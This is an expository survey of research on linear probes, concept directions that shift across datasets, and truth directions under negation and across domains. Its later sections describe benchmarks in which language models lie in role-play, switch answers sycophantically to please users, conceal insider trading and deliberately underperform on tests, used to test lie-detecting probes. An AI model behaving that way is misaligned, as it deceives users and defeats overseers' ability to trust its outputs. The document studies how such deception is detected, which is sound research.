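# Concept directions that change with the data: why one linear probe can fail across subsets, and how to model the variation

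## What a concept direction is and how it can fail on new data

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into lists of numbers, layer after layer, until the last layer produces an output. The list it computes at one layer and one position in the input is called an activation. An activation is a vector, a point in a space with one axis for each number, and in language models it often has several thousand numbers. To learn what information is present at a given layer, researchers train a linear probe on its activations. The probe is a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the numbers to predict whether a concept applies to the input, for example whether a statement is true. Its weights form a vector in the same space as the activations, called a concept direction, and inputs with the concept should lie further along it than inputs without.

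Probes of this kind take little compute because they need only one pass through the model and no generated text. The direction can also be used for steering, where a researcher adds a multiple of it to the activations to change the model's output. But Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, call the transfer of probes between datasets "notoriously brittle". Adding a negation or changing the prompt format can be enough to make a probe fail. Sometimes the ranking even reverses, so that false statements score above true ones.

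### Finding a direction and scoring it

Write h for an activation and w for the weights. A logistic probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where w·h is the weighted sum, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result p estimates the probability that the concept applies. Training looks for the w and b that keep −log p small on examples with the concept and −log(1 − p) small on examples without it. Since p passes one half exactly where w·h + b = 0, the boundary between the two predictions is a flat surface at right angles to w. Changing b slides that surface along w without tilting it.

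A simpler method, difference of means, needs no training. Its direction is the mean activation of the examples with the concept minus the mean activation of those without it, w = μ₊ − μ₋. The threshold is halfway between the two mean scores. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses this direction on the grounds that it has more causal influence on a model's output than the logistic direction. However, the difference of means ignores how the activations scatter around their means, and a classifier does better when it puts less weight on noisy axes. Multiplying by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix Σ corrects for this and gives Fisher's discriminant, w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). The two directions point the same way when the noise is independent and equal on every axis.

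Accuracy is the share of examples that fall on the correct side of the threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random example with the concept scores above a random example without it; 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means that the order has reversed. Only the order of the scores matters for AUROC, so it does not depend on b at all. If the scores follow a bell curve in each class, there is a textbook formula:

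AUROC = Φ(SNR/√2)

Here the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the distance between the two class means along w, divided by the standard deviation along w. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, add that Fisher's direction attains the highest possible SNR and that, for bell-shaped classes with the same covariance, no nonlinear classifier can beat it.

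### One direction for each environment

An environment is a source or subset of data with its own distribution: a topic, a question format, a preceding conversation, a population group. Let w_e be the best direction in environment e, and split it in two:

w_e = w_0 + d_e

The shared direction w_0 should separate the concept in every environment under study. The environment-specific component d_e is the vector added to w_0 to get the best direction in environment e. If every d_e is zero, one probe works for all the data. The split is not unique, because one could add any vector to w_0 and subtract it from every d_e, so it needs a convention. The simplest is to require that the d_e average to zero. Estimating the two parts from limited data is a separate problem, which comes up with harmful prompts.

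In a simple example, activations have two axes and the concept's direction differs between environments A and B. In A, the mean activation is (1, 2) for inputs with the concept and (−1, −2) for inputs without it. In B, the means are (1, −2) and (−1, 2), respectively. In both environments, the two classes are equally common, and activations scatter around their class mean independently on each axis with a standard deviation of 1.

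The best direction in A is (1, 2). The class means lie 2√5 ≈ 4.47 standard deviations apart along it, so AUROC is Φ(4.47/√2) = 0.999. In B, the same direction gives inputs with the concept a mean score of 1·1 + 2·(−2) = −3, and those without it +3. The scores have a standard deviation of √5, so the SNR is −6/√5 ≈ −2.68 and AUROC is Φ(−1.90) = 0.03. The probe still carries plenty of information in B, since reversing its sign would give an AUROC of 0.97, but reversing it requires knowing that the data come from B.

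The direction (1, 0), which uses the first axis alone, has an SNR of 2 in both environments.

| Direction | AUROC in A | AUROC in B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), best in A | 0.999 | 0.03 |
| (1, −2), best in B | 0.03 | 0.999 |
| (1, 0), shared | 0.92 | 0.92 |

So w_0 is (1, 0), with d_A = (0, 2) and d_B = (0, −2). The shared direction works equally well in A and B, but less well than the best direction for each. In A, the best direction puts about one pair in 1,300 in the wrong order, while the shared direction does so for about one in 13. Accuracy at the midpoint threshold drops from 98.7% to 84.1%. Training a single probe on equal amounts of A and B also gives the shared direction, because the differences on the second axis cancel. Unequal amounts tilt the probe towards the larger environment.

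Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study just this arrangement, with shape as the concept and colour as the environment: they measure the direction from circle to square once among red objects and once among blue ones. Their measure of agreement is α, the cosine of the angle between the two directions, and they show that the error rate of a probe carried from red to blue is approximately Φ(−α·‖u‖/2s), where ‖u‖ is the distance between the blue class means and s the standard deviation of the blue scores. In the example α is −0.6 and the formula gives an error rate of 91%. If the shared and environment-specific parts are at right angles, and the latter only changes sign between environments, then

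α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν)

with ν the squared length of the environment-specific part over that of the shared part. This tells us when to expect reversed answers. As long as the shared part is longer, a transferred probe does better than chance; once the environment-specific part is longer, it does worse.

Comparing directions by angle works here because the noise is equal on all axes, which is rarely true of real activations. Ying and colleagues compared probes across 24 datasets and three language models, and measured how well a probe's AUROC on the target data can be predicted from its similarity to a probe trained on that data. In the worst condition, ordinary cosine similarity explained only 6% of the variance. A version that weights directions by how much the target data vary along them explained at least 93% in every condition. It requires labelled data from the target environment, so it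 is more useful for understanding a failure than for predicting one.

### A turned concept or a correlated feature

A and B could have arisen in two ways. In the first, the concept itself is represented differently in the two environments. Making a statement true moves the activation along both axes, and the context determines which way it moves along the second. The difference between the classes then really does point in a different direction in B than in A.

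In the other explanation, only the first axis encodes the concept. The second encodes something else, such as statement length. In A, the true statements happen to be long and the false ones short, while in B the reverse holds. Length is then a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label but isn't part of the concept. Training on A still puts weight on length because doing so lowers the loss.

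*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can use a correlated feature even when the concept's own features are sufficient. The proof assumes the most favourable case, in which the concept has its own separate axes and those axes alone classify every training example correctly. On such data, logistic training tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest examples. If a correlated feature has the right sign on just those nearest examples, putting a little weight on it moves the boundary away from them and widens the margin. The probe therefore uses the feature even though doing so doesn't improve its accuracy.

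A probe's accuracy is weak evidence of what it detects, because much of that accuracy can come from features that merely correlate with the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object in photographs, using activations from a standard image classifier. For each object, they then trained a second probe, using the first probe's false positives as the positive examples. The second horse probe, for example, was trained on images that the first had wrongly flagged as containing a horse, and its training set contained no horses. On new images, the second probes still detected the real objects with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The mean cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for sinks and toilets. Each probe had only 50 positive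 and 50 negative training images, few enough for a boundary to separate them perfectly, so larger training sets might reduce the problem.

No analysis of the activations from A and B can decide between the two stories, because both assign the same probability to every combination of activation, label and environment. Every statistic therefore comes out the same under both, and a larger sample from A and B only estimates the same means more precisely. The choice still matters because we should drop the second axis if it encodes length, but if it belongs to the concept, dropping it throws away signal that a correction for each environment could recover.

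Deciding whether the second axis represents truth or length requires a different kind of data. The most direct option is matched pairs, in which a statement from A is paired with a version of the same length but the opposite truth value. Changing the truth moves the activation by (2, 4) on average if both axes represent truth, but by (2, 0) if the second represents length. Kumar and colleagues use this idea to define a concept's own features as those that change when one changes the concept in the input. In practice, it is hard to change only the truth of a sentence.

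Another way is to intervene on the model. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes a direction that separates two classes from a direction along which an activation must move for the model to treat the concept as having the opposite value. A probe's accuracy only tests whether a direction separates the classes. Adding a multiple of the second axis to the activations tests whether moving along it changes the model's judgements of truth. One can also collect a further environment in which long and short statements are equally often true. If the second axis is length, it should stop predicting the label there.

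### The direction holds but the threshold moves

A probe can also fail when its direction is still good. Suppose environment C is the same as A except that every activation is shifted by (1, 2), perhaps because all the texts are in a different style. The mean of the negative class is now (0, 0), which is on the boundary of the probe from A, so the probe misclassifies half of the negatives. Accuracy falls from 98.7% to about 75%. AUROC stays at 0.999 because the shift adds the same amount to every score, and lowering b by 5 restores the original accuracy.

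Something close to this happens in medical question answering. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) tests probes for correctness in four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. It uses 500 medical exam questions, each paired with a correct and a wrong answer, which a language model rewrote in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's wording, clinical notes and colloquial English. The probes were trained on the textbook versions. On questions outside the training set, AUROC fell by about 0.10 on average when the style changed. The best cutoff changed much more. For Llama-3-8B, the cutoff on p that best separated correct from wrong answers was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patients' wording, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial English. Each value comes from just 200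 test items and is surely rough, but similar swings appeared in all four models. With the cutoff fixed on textbook prose, the probe would have looked much worse in the other styles than it was at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

Resetting a threshold takes only a handful of labelled examples, but it does not fix every failure. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), five probes that detect risky prompts had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test set, but 0.701 to 0.860 on 70 closely matched pairs, each with one harmless member. A shifted threshold cannot explain this drop, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Choosing new thresholds on matched pairs still left error rates of 0.229 to 0.329.

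### Why anyone expects a shared direction

The usual reason to expect w_0 to exist is the linear representation hypothesis, which the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) states as the claim that language models encode high-level concepts as linear directions in their activations. A formal version by Park and colleagues, restated in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), requires that moving an activation along the direction raise the probability that the attribute holds. Empirical support includes the directions that other researchers have found for places and dates. On the theoretical side, *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that training by gradient descent to predict the next word favours linear encodings. The exact statement of the hypothesis is less settled. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a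 Group Action* (2026) describes it as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that the architecture of transformers, the networks behind current language models, makes a stable subspace necessary. The argument starts with the linear maps that parts of a transformer use to pass information on. The last of these, the unembedding matrix, turns the final activation into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Suppose such a map makes a feature readable, meaning that the dot product of some fixed vector w_f with the activation h depends only on the feature. If two contexts have the same value of the feature, their activations can then differ only at right angles to w_f. Everything that matters for reading the feature therefore lies in a subspace that depends on the feature and the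 map, not on the context.

The conclusion follows from the premise, but the premise already contains most of it. Supposing that one fixed vector reads the feature in every context means supposing a shared direction, and whether truth or harmfulness has one is still an open question. Even if a shared direction exists, a probe may not find it. In the example above, the model might read the concept through (1, 0) alone, and a probe trained in A would still come out as (1, 2). For features with two values, the paper's appendix derives a single direction from the fact that one dimension is enough to separate two classes, but the other dimensions can still carry signal. Saurez and colleagues list as open the question of when an invariant subspace shrinks to a single direction, and they exempt features that work through nonlinear gating.

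Their experiment suggests, more narrowly, that linear outputs probably push networks towards linear encodings. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 with a nonlinear output stage in place of the usual linear one. The network reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on its activations reached only about 20%, except in training runs where the activations formed a regular circular pattern. They did not test whether an encoding keeps the same direction when the topic changes.

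On that, Yang and colleagues are more helpful, because they treat agreement between environments as a matter of degree. For a simple linear network they solve the whole course of training and obtain the final value

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y))/(1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

where ν_x and ν_y are the ratio ν from above, measured in the network's inputs and in its training targets. Agreement becomes perfect only if the environment-specific part is absent from one or the other. A deeper image network that they trained on pictures of coloured shapes levelled off well below 1. On this account an environment-specific component is the ordinary outcome, and what varies from case to case is its size.

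### Three ways to test a probe

A linear probe's high accuracy on the training distribution is not enough to show that the model represents the concept linearly. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Klindt (2026) points out that any sufficiently rich set of features, even a random one, permits a linear readout, and proposes performance outside the training distribution as one of several further checks. The cases below use three arrangements of training and test data.

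A same-environment test trains and tests a linear probe on separate examples from one environment. It shows how well a linear probe can do in that environment, which one must know to interpret a poor transfer score. Hai and Li describe a gender probe that has an AUROC of 1.0 on sentences that all mention gender and 0.70 on a realistic corpus where about seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute. The score is lower because most of the inputs contain nothing to detect, not because the concept direction changed, so a new probe trained on that corpus would have the same limit.

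Pairwise transfer means training a probe in one environment and testing it in another, for every ordered pair. The results form a matrix with the same-environment scores on its diagonal. When Mishra and colleagues tested their textbook probes on MedMCQA, a second collection of medical exam questions, AUROC fell by 0.21, to between 0.52 and 0.60. Probes can work on MedMCQA, since ones trained on a rewritten sample of it reached 0.77 on held-out questions, although that figure is imprecise because there were only 20 of them. Transfer from MedMCQA to the first exam gave 0.61. Changing the medical specialty within the first exam lowered AUROC by only 0.03. Mishra and colleagues ruled out question format as the cause because rewriting MedMCQA items in the style of the first exam left AUROC at 0.56. They suspect the way MedMCQA's writers composed the wrong answers, but say this is a guess by elimination.

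The third arrangement is to train on all environments but one, test on the one left out, and repeat for each environment. It comes closest to the situation of someone who has gathered varied data and must apply a probe to a new source. Training on several environments also gives environment-specific components a chance to cancel. With only A and B, the arrangement is the same as pairwise transfer. The choice of what to leave out also matters. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which applies the method to detectors of malicious prompts, notes that an earlier probe was tested on held-out types of attack, but its training and test examples came from the same datasets, so the test could miss shortcuts specific to a dataset. *Latent Undertow* (2026) leaves out whole datasets, training on 28 of its 29 at a time. It keeps the threshold at 0.5 because tuning it on each new dataset would measure the tuning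 as well as the probe. Its best type of probe had an AUROC of 0.998 on familiar data and averaged 0.918 on the left-out datasets that contained both classes.

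## True and false statements with and without negation

Adding "not" to a factual statement reverses its truth value and changes little else, which makes negation a simple test for a truth probe. One environment contains affirmative statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and the other negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in France". A shared truth direction should rank true statements above false ones in both environments.

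### Early probes failed on negated statements

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. The networks also worked on topics they hadn't been trained on, but few of the statements contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these classifiers for LLaMA 30b, using activations from layers 52, 56 and 60 of 60, and tested them on negated statements. On scientific facts, accuracy was 81% to 83% for affirmative statements and 37% to 41% for negated ones. On statements about companies, it was 72% to 77% for affirmative statements and 43% to 56% for negated ones.

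About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have given 50%. Changing the threshold would not have fixed the worst of these results. If the scores of true and false statements follow bell curves of equal width and true statements tend to score higher, every threshold classifies at least half of a balanced test set correctly. An accuracy of 37% therefore suggests that true statements tended to score lower than false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative versions of the test statements to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the classifiers had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

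Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for such a feature in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They plotted the 13-billion-parameter model's activations for statements about cities and for the negations of those statements. In early layers, the direction from false to true in one set was opposite to that in the other. The two directions were roughly at right angles around layer 12 and lined up in later layers.

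Their explanation involves truth, which predicts the label in both sets, and a second feature, which might be "close association", meaning that the city and the country belong together. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so association correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Text probability behaves similarly. For LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for the city statements and −0.63 for their negations. But truth probes must pick up something besides probability, because probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where true statements were improbable.

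Training probes on city statements together with their negations improved average transfer to other datasets, mostly because the probes got better at negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. When Marks and Tegmark added the difference-of-means direction from this training to the 13-billion-parameter model's activations for false Spanish translations, its true-or-false answers moved 85% of the way to those it gave for true translations. A direction from affirmative statements alone moved them 77% of the way. The test used only affirmative sentences, so it does not show how the same shift would affect negated ones.

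### A general direction and one that flips

These results left open whether there is one truth direction or a separate one for each type of statement. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, answered with a model that has two directions. It approximates the activation h of a statement in dataset i as

h ≈ μ_i + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ_i is the mean activation of the dataset, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

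For affirmative statements, p = 1 and the formula becomes

h ≈ μ_i + τ·(t_G + t_P)

For affirmative statements, p = 1 and the mean of the true statements minus the mean of the false ones is 2(t_G + t_P). A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements always mixes the two directions, because nothing in its training data distinguishes them. For negated statements, p = −1 and the difference is 2(t_G − t_P). In the notation of the previous section, t_G is the shared direction w_0, and the environment-specific components are t_P and −t_P.

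We can now work out what the affirmative probe does with negated statements. Along t_G + t_P, the mean score of true negated statements exceeds that of false ones by

2(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

The cross terms cancel even if t_G and t_P are not at right angles, so the rule from the previous section also holds here. The ranking reverses once the environment-specific part is longer than the shared part.

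Suppose instead that a share q of the training statements is affirmative, that true and false are equally common in each group, and that we first subtract each dataset's mean. The difference of means is then proportional to

t_G + (2q − 1)·t_P

When q = 1, this is the affirmative probe again. When there are equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, q = 1/2 and t_P drops out.

The product τ·p is +1 when the city and country match, as in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 when they don't. So t_P tracks whether the statement would be true without the "not", which is close to what Marks and Tegmark meant by association. On this reading, t_P is a correlated feature and not part of how the model represents truth. One could equally say that the truth direction turns when "not" appears. As with environments A and B, activations alone are not enough to tell which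 reading is right. Bürger and colleagues leave interventions on the two directions to future work.

The model's main claim is that the same t_G and t_P fit several topics. For a single topic it would hold trivially, because any two vectors can be written as a sum and a difference. Bürger and colleagues used six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and the home countries of inventors. They estimated the directions by least squares from activations at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, leaving out one topic at a time for testing. Along t_G, AUROC was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along t_P, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

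They also checked whether two directions are enough. After averaging out variation unrelated to truth, they found that the first two principal components, the directions of greatest variance, accounted for more than 60% of the remaining variance. These components nearly matched t_G and t_P, with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or", or translated into German, did not produce a third large component, but smaller ones do exist. When the researchers removed t_G and t_P from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. Each topic seems to have its own features that correlate with truth, which is why they trained on equal numbers of statements from each.

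### A classifier built on the general direction

Bürger and colleagues turned this into a classifier called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). It takes four steps:

1. Estimate t_G from equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements.
2. Train a logistic probe to tell affirmative from negated statements. Its direction detects the presence of a negation and is not the same as t_P.
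3. Reduce each activation to two numbers, its projections on these two directions.
4. Train a logistic classifier for truth on the two numbers.

Affirmative and negated statements need somewhat different thresholds along t_G, so the last step can use the negation score to raise or lower the threshold.

On topics left out of training, TTPD was 93.9% accurate. Trained on the same balanced data, logistic regression reached 94.6% and a difference-of-means probe reached 92.2%. Both also benefit from the balance, so most of the improvement over a probe trained only on affirmative statements seems to come from the training data rather than the classifier.

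TTPD had a clearer advantage on lies the model told in role-play, for example as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. Bürger and colleagues generated 208 replies, which the first author sorted by hand into 49 clear lies, 55 clearly truthful replies and 104 others. On the clear cases, TTPD was 93.8% accurate, the difference-of-means probe 90.5% and logistic regression 79%. The direction t_G separated lies from truthful replies almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 1.00, compared with 0.86 for the logistic regression direction. On the 18 replies that the first author judged to be ambiguous lies, TTPD was 59% accurate.

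Many of TTPD's remaining errors come from the threshold. In the city dataset, nearly all of the roughly 200 statements it misclassified were false, although the AUROC along t_G was 1.0. Bürger and colleagues suspect that learning the direction before the threshold, as TTPD does, helps the direction transfer but makes the threshold transfer less well.

### The balance shifts from layer to layer

The results above all came from a single layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained logistic probes at every layer of four instruction-tuned models, two Llama models and two of Google's Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Of their nine tasks, F0 uses the affirmative city statements and F1 uses the negated ones.

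| Task | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | one fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| F1 | one fact and a negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| F2 | two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
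| F5 | two counts over six cities | as F4, with a number for each of two countries |
| A1 | one arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on F0 was nearly perfect on new F0 statements from layer 4 onwards. But on F1 its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so it ranked almost every false negated statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the F0 probe worked well on F1 too. Performance on affirmative statements alone would therefore have given no reason to prefer layer 16 to layer 6.

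Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the truth-related variance t_P and t_G explain. At layer 7 the shares were about 0.38 for t_P and 0.1 for t_G. At layer 12 they were about 0.33 each, and by layer 16 t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was falling.

These shares fit the calculation above quite well. If they are proportional to the squared lengths of the two directions, and the directions are at right angles, then at layer 7 ν is about 3.8 and the cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions is about −0.58. The affirmative probe should therefore give reversed answers on negated statements. At layer 12 the cosine is about 0, which matches the right angle that Marks and Tegmark found at the same layer of an older model. Under the same assumptions, a difference-of-means probe at layer 7 would rank negated statements in reverse if more than about 63% of its training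 data were affirmative. At layer 12, it would fall to chance on them only if all its training data were affirmative.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth does not take up two dimensions in general, and that the two-dimensional subspace appears only in the layers where the model passes from one direction to the other. That seems right about the number of dimensions. Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there relative to their scatter, and t_G and t_P are also equally strong at that layer. A few layers earlier or later, one direction dominates. But Bürger and colleagues' equation can still hold at every layer if the lengths of t_G and t_P change. If t_P tracks whether the city and country match, then the early layers mostly represent the match, and the effect of "not" on the truth value appears later.

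### Harder statements and explicit instructions

Negation adds only one step to looking up a fact. Probes trained and tested on the same task were nearly perfect in early to middle layers for F0 to F3. For F4, F5 and arithmetic, which need more steps, the truth direction emerged in much later layers and was usually weaker.

Transfer to the harder tasks was poor even late in the network. At layer 25, probes trained on F0 worked well on F1 and F2 but not on F4 or F5. A probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of 0.57 on F4, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on F4. This may be because F3 does not require counting, since one can check whether both cities are in the country. When Poulis and colleagues lengthened the list from two cities to three, same-task performance fell almost to its level for five. Transfer declined similarly in arithmetic. Probes trained on A1 did much worse on A2 and even worse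 on A3, and an A2 probe stayed below 0.65 on A3.

It's less clear that difficulty changes the truth direction itself. Poulis and colleagues argue that the model must have some information about the answer to F4, since a probe trained on F4 reaches 0.82. But they acknowledge that such a probe can also use features that merely correlate with the label. They did not check whether the model answers these questions correctly. If it often cannot count the German cities in a list, its activations don't reliably represent whether the statement is true. Harder statements are also longer, and the design doesn't separate the effects of length and difficulty.

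Poulis and colleagues also tested prompts that put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. With these prompts, the truth directions for F0 to F2 were almost at right angles to those for the bare statements, and F0 and F1 probes trained on bare statements lost much of their accuracy in some layers. The truth directions were similar across differently worded instructions.

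The instruction also helped some probes transfer to other tasks. At layer 25 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the mean AUROC of A1 probes on tasks F0–F2 rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and that of A2 probes, which had transferred weakly without an instruction, reached 0.96. In the Gemma models, the instruction mainly improved transfer from the counting tasks to F0–F2. Transfer to the harder factual tasks stayed low in all four models.

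Control prompts suggest that the request to judge correctness caused this improvement, but only part of the change in direction. A meaningless phrase of the same length, followed by the statement and "Answer:", also rotated the truth directions, though less, and did not improve transfer. When the prompt began with the question but did not end with "Answer:", the directions stayed close to those for bare statements. So the question alone is not enough, and the model may also need a cue that a verdict comes next.

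### Do more capable models transfer better?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue instead that the failures on negation come from the language model rather than the probe, and that they disappear as models become more capable. They trained probes on affirmative statements from each of Bürger and colleagues' six topics and tested them on the negations of the same statements. In Llama-2-7B the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. From the chat version of Llama-2-13B upwards, linear probes and small neural networks performed similarly.

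In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest one way capability could matter. They trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tend to occur alongside other true statements, so recognising truth helps predict what comes next. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps and learned to separate true from false statements linearly only much later. If large models learn in the same order, a weaker one could have memorised many facts and still lack a good truth direction. But this is a toy model, and it offers little evidence about when negation starts to work.

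Bao and colleagues also report that probes generalize to statements joined by "and" or "or". They trained these probes on all the simple statements, including negated ones, so t_P had already largely cancelled out. The result agrees with Bürger and colleagues' findings, but it does not show that a direction learned only from affirmative statements transfers.

Bao and colleagues and Poulis and colleagues disagree less about negation than it seems. Bao and colleagues use a lenient criterion, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. They also probed each model at a single layer, again the one with the greatest separation between true and false. For the Llama-3.1-8B models this was layer 12 or 13, close to the point where t_G and t_P are equally strong. The affirmative probe should be near chance there, with small differences between topics deciding whether its AUROC exceeds 0.5, so success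 on four of six topics is about what one would expect. Poulis and colleagues found good transfer a few layers later in the instruction-tuned version of the same model, although they tested negation only on cities. The failures in the 8-billion model may therefore come from probing at too early a layer rather than from a lack of capability.

The 70-billion-parameter models are harder to explain this way, because Bao and colleagues probed them at layer 33 of 80, only slightly deeper in relative terms. Perhaps t_G overtakes t_P earlier in larger models. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar effect of size with statements such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven". In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated along opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", but in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated along the same direction for both. Poulis and colleagues studied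 models with up to 9 billion parameters. Probing every layer of a 70-billion-parameter model would show whether t_P still dominates its early layers.

Layer depth and model size do not explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result. They used three layers from roughly the last seventh of a 33-billion-parameter model, where one would expect t_G to dominate, and still got accuracies well below chance. Their classifiers were nonlinear networks with three hidden layers, trained almost entirely on affirmative statements, and could have fitted features that a linear probe would miss. They also took activations at the last word of each statement rather than the full stop. This made little difference in their initial tests, but Marks and Tegmark found that activations at the last word sometimes vary mainly with the word itself, which would favour a feature such as association.

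## Truth across subject areas and kinds of lying

The negation experiments mostly used simple facts, such as which country a city is in. Statements can also be true by definition, by logic or within a story, and a model can give a false answer because someone asked it to or because it agrees too readily with a user. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether one direction covers all of these cases. They propose that a model's activations contain some truth directions that work in all domains, some that work in a few and some that work in only one. A probe trained on a single domain would then pick up a mixture of these directions, and how well it transfers to other domains would depend on the mixture.

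### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

For four of the five kinds of truth, Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote true claims, then made false versions by negating them, changing a number or substituting wrong information. The researchers removed poor claims by hand, which left about 600 true and 600 false claims of each kind. The data for the fifth kind, ethical truth, are 4,000 short examples adapted from an existing dataset. In each example, a user describes an action and the assistant replies "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong".

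| Dataset | True or honest | False or dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
| Ethical | a correct verdict on an action | an incorrect verdict |
| Sycophantic lying | the model gives its original answer, which the user also prefers | the model drops its original answer for the user's |
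| Expectation-inverted lying | a false statement, when the user expects falsehoods | a true statement, when the user expects falsehoods |

Ying and colleagues collected sycophantic lies by asking the model multiple-choice exam questions in science and mathematics, then asking each question again with a short biography of the user, for example a physics professor at Stanford. The user also said which answer they believed was right. If the model switched to the user's answer, the researchers counted it as a lie. In the honest counterpart, the biography and question were the same, but the user preferred the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't separate them by detecting agreement.

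Some switches may not be lies. Llama-3.3-70B switched in only 8.5% of cases, and more often when it had been less confident in its original answer. When it deferred to a professor in those cases, its belief may have changed. Ying and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only answers to which the model had given a probability above 0.5. They got similar results when they kept only questions the model had originally answered correctly.

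The expectation-inverted dataset takes true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell's work and puts the request "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" before them. The user now expects falsehoods, so a true statement counts as the lie, and the labels are the reverse of literal truth.

Ying and colleagues also used three older benchmarks in which models lie in their own words, by playing a role, hiding insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a test. Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained logistic probes on activations from layer 33, averaged over the words of the response. They chose a layer and type of probe that transferred well between the five kinds of truth, so the scores for those transfers are probably a little too high.

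### Which probes transfer

Every probe did well on new examples from its own dataset. Probes for the five kinds of truth also worked well on one another's datasets and on some of the older benchmarks, but this pattern did not hold for the two new kinds of lying.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| any dataset | the same dataset | above 0.95 |
| definitional truth | empirical truth | 0.99 |
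| sycophantic lying | definitional truth | 0.60 |
| the five kinds of truth | sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying | about 0.55 |
| expectation-inverted lying | the five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |

A probe trained on all domains together scored about as well on each one as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist and that training on one domain fails to find them.

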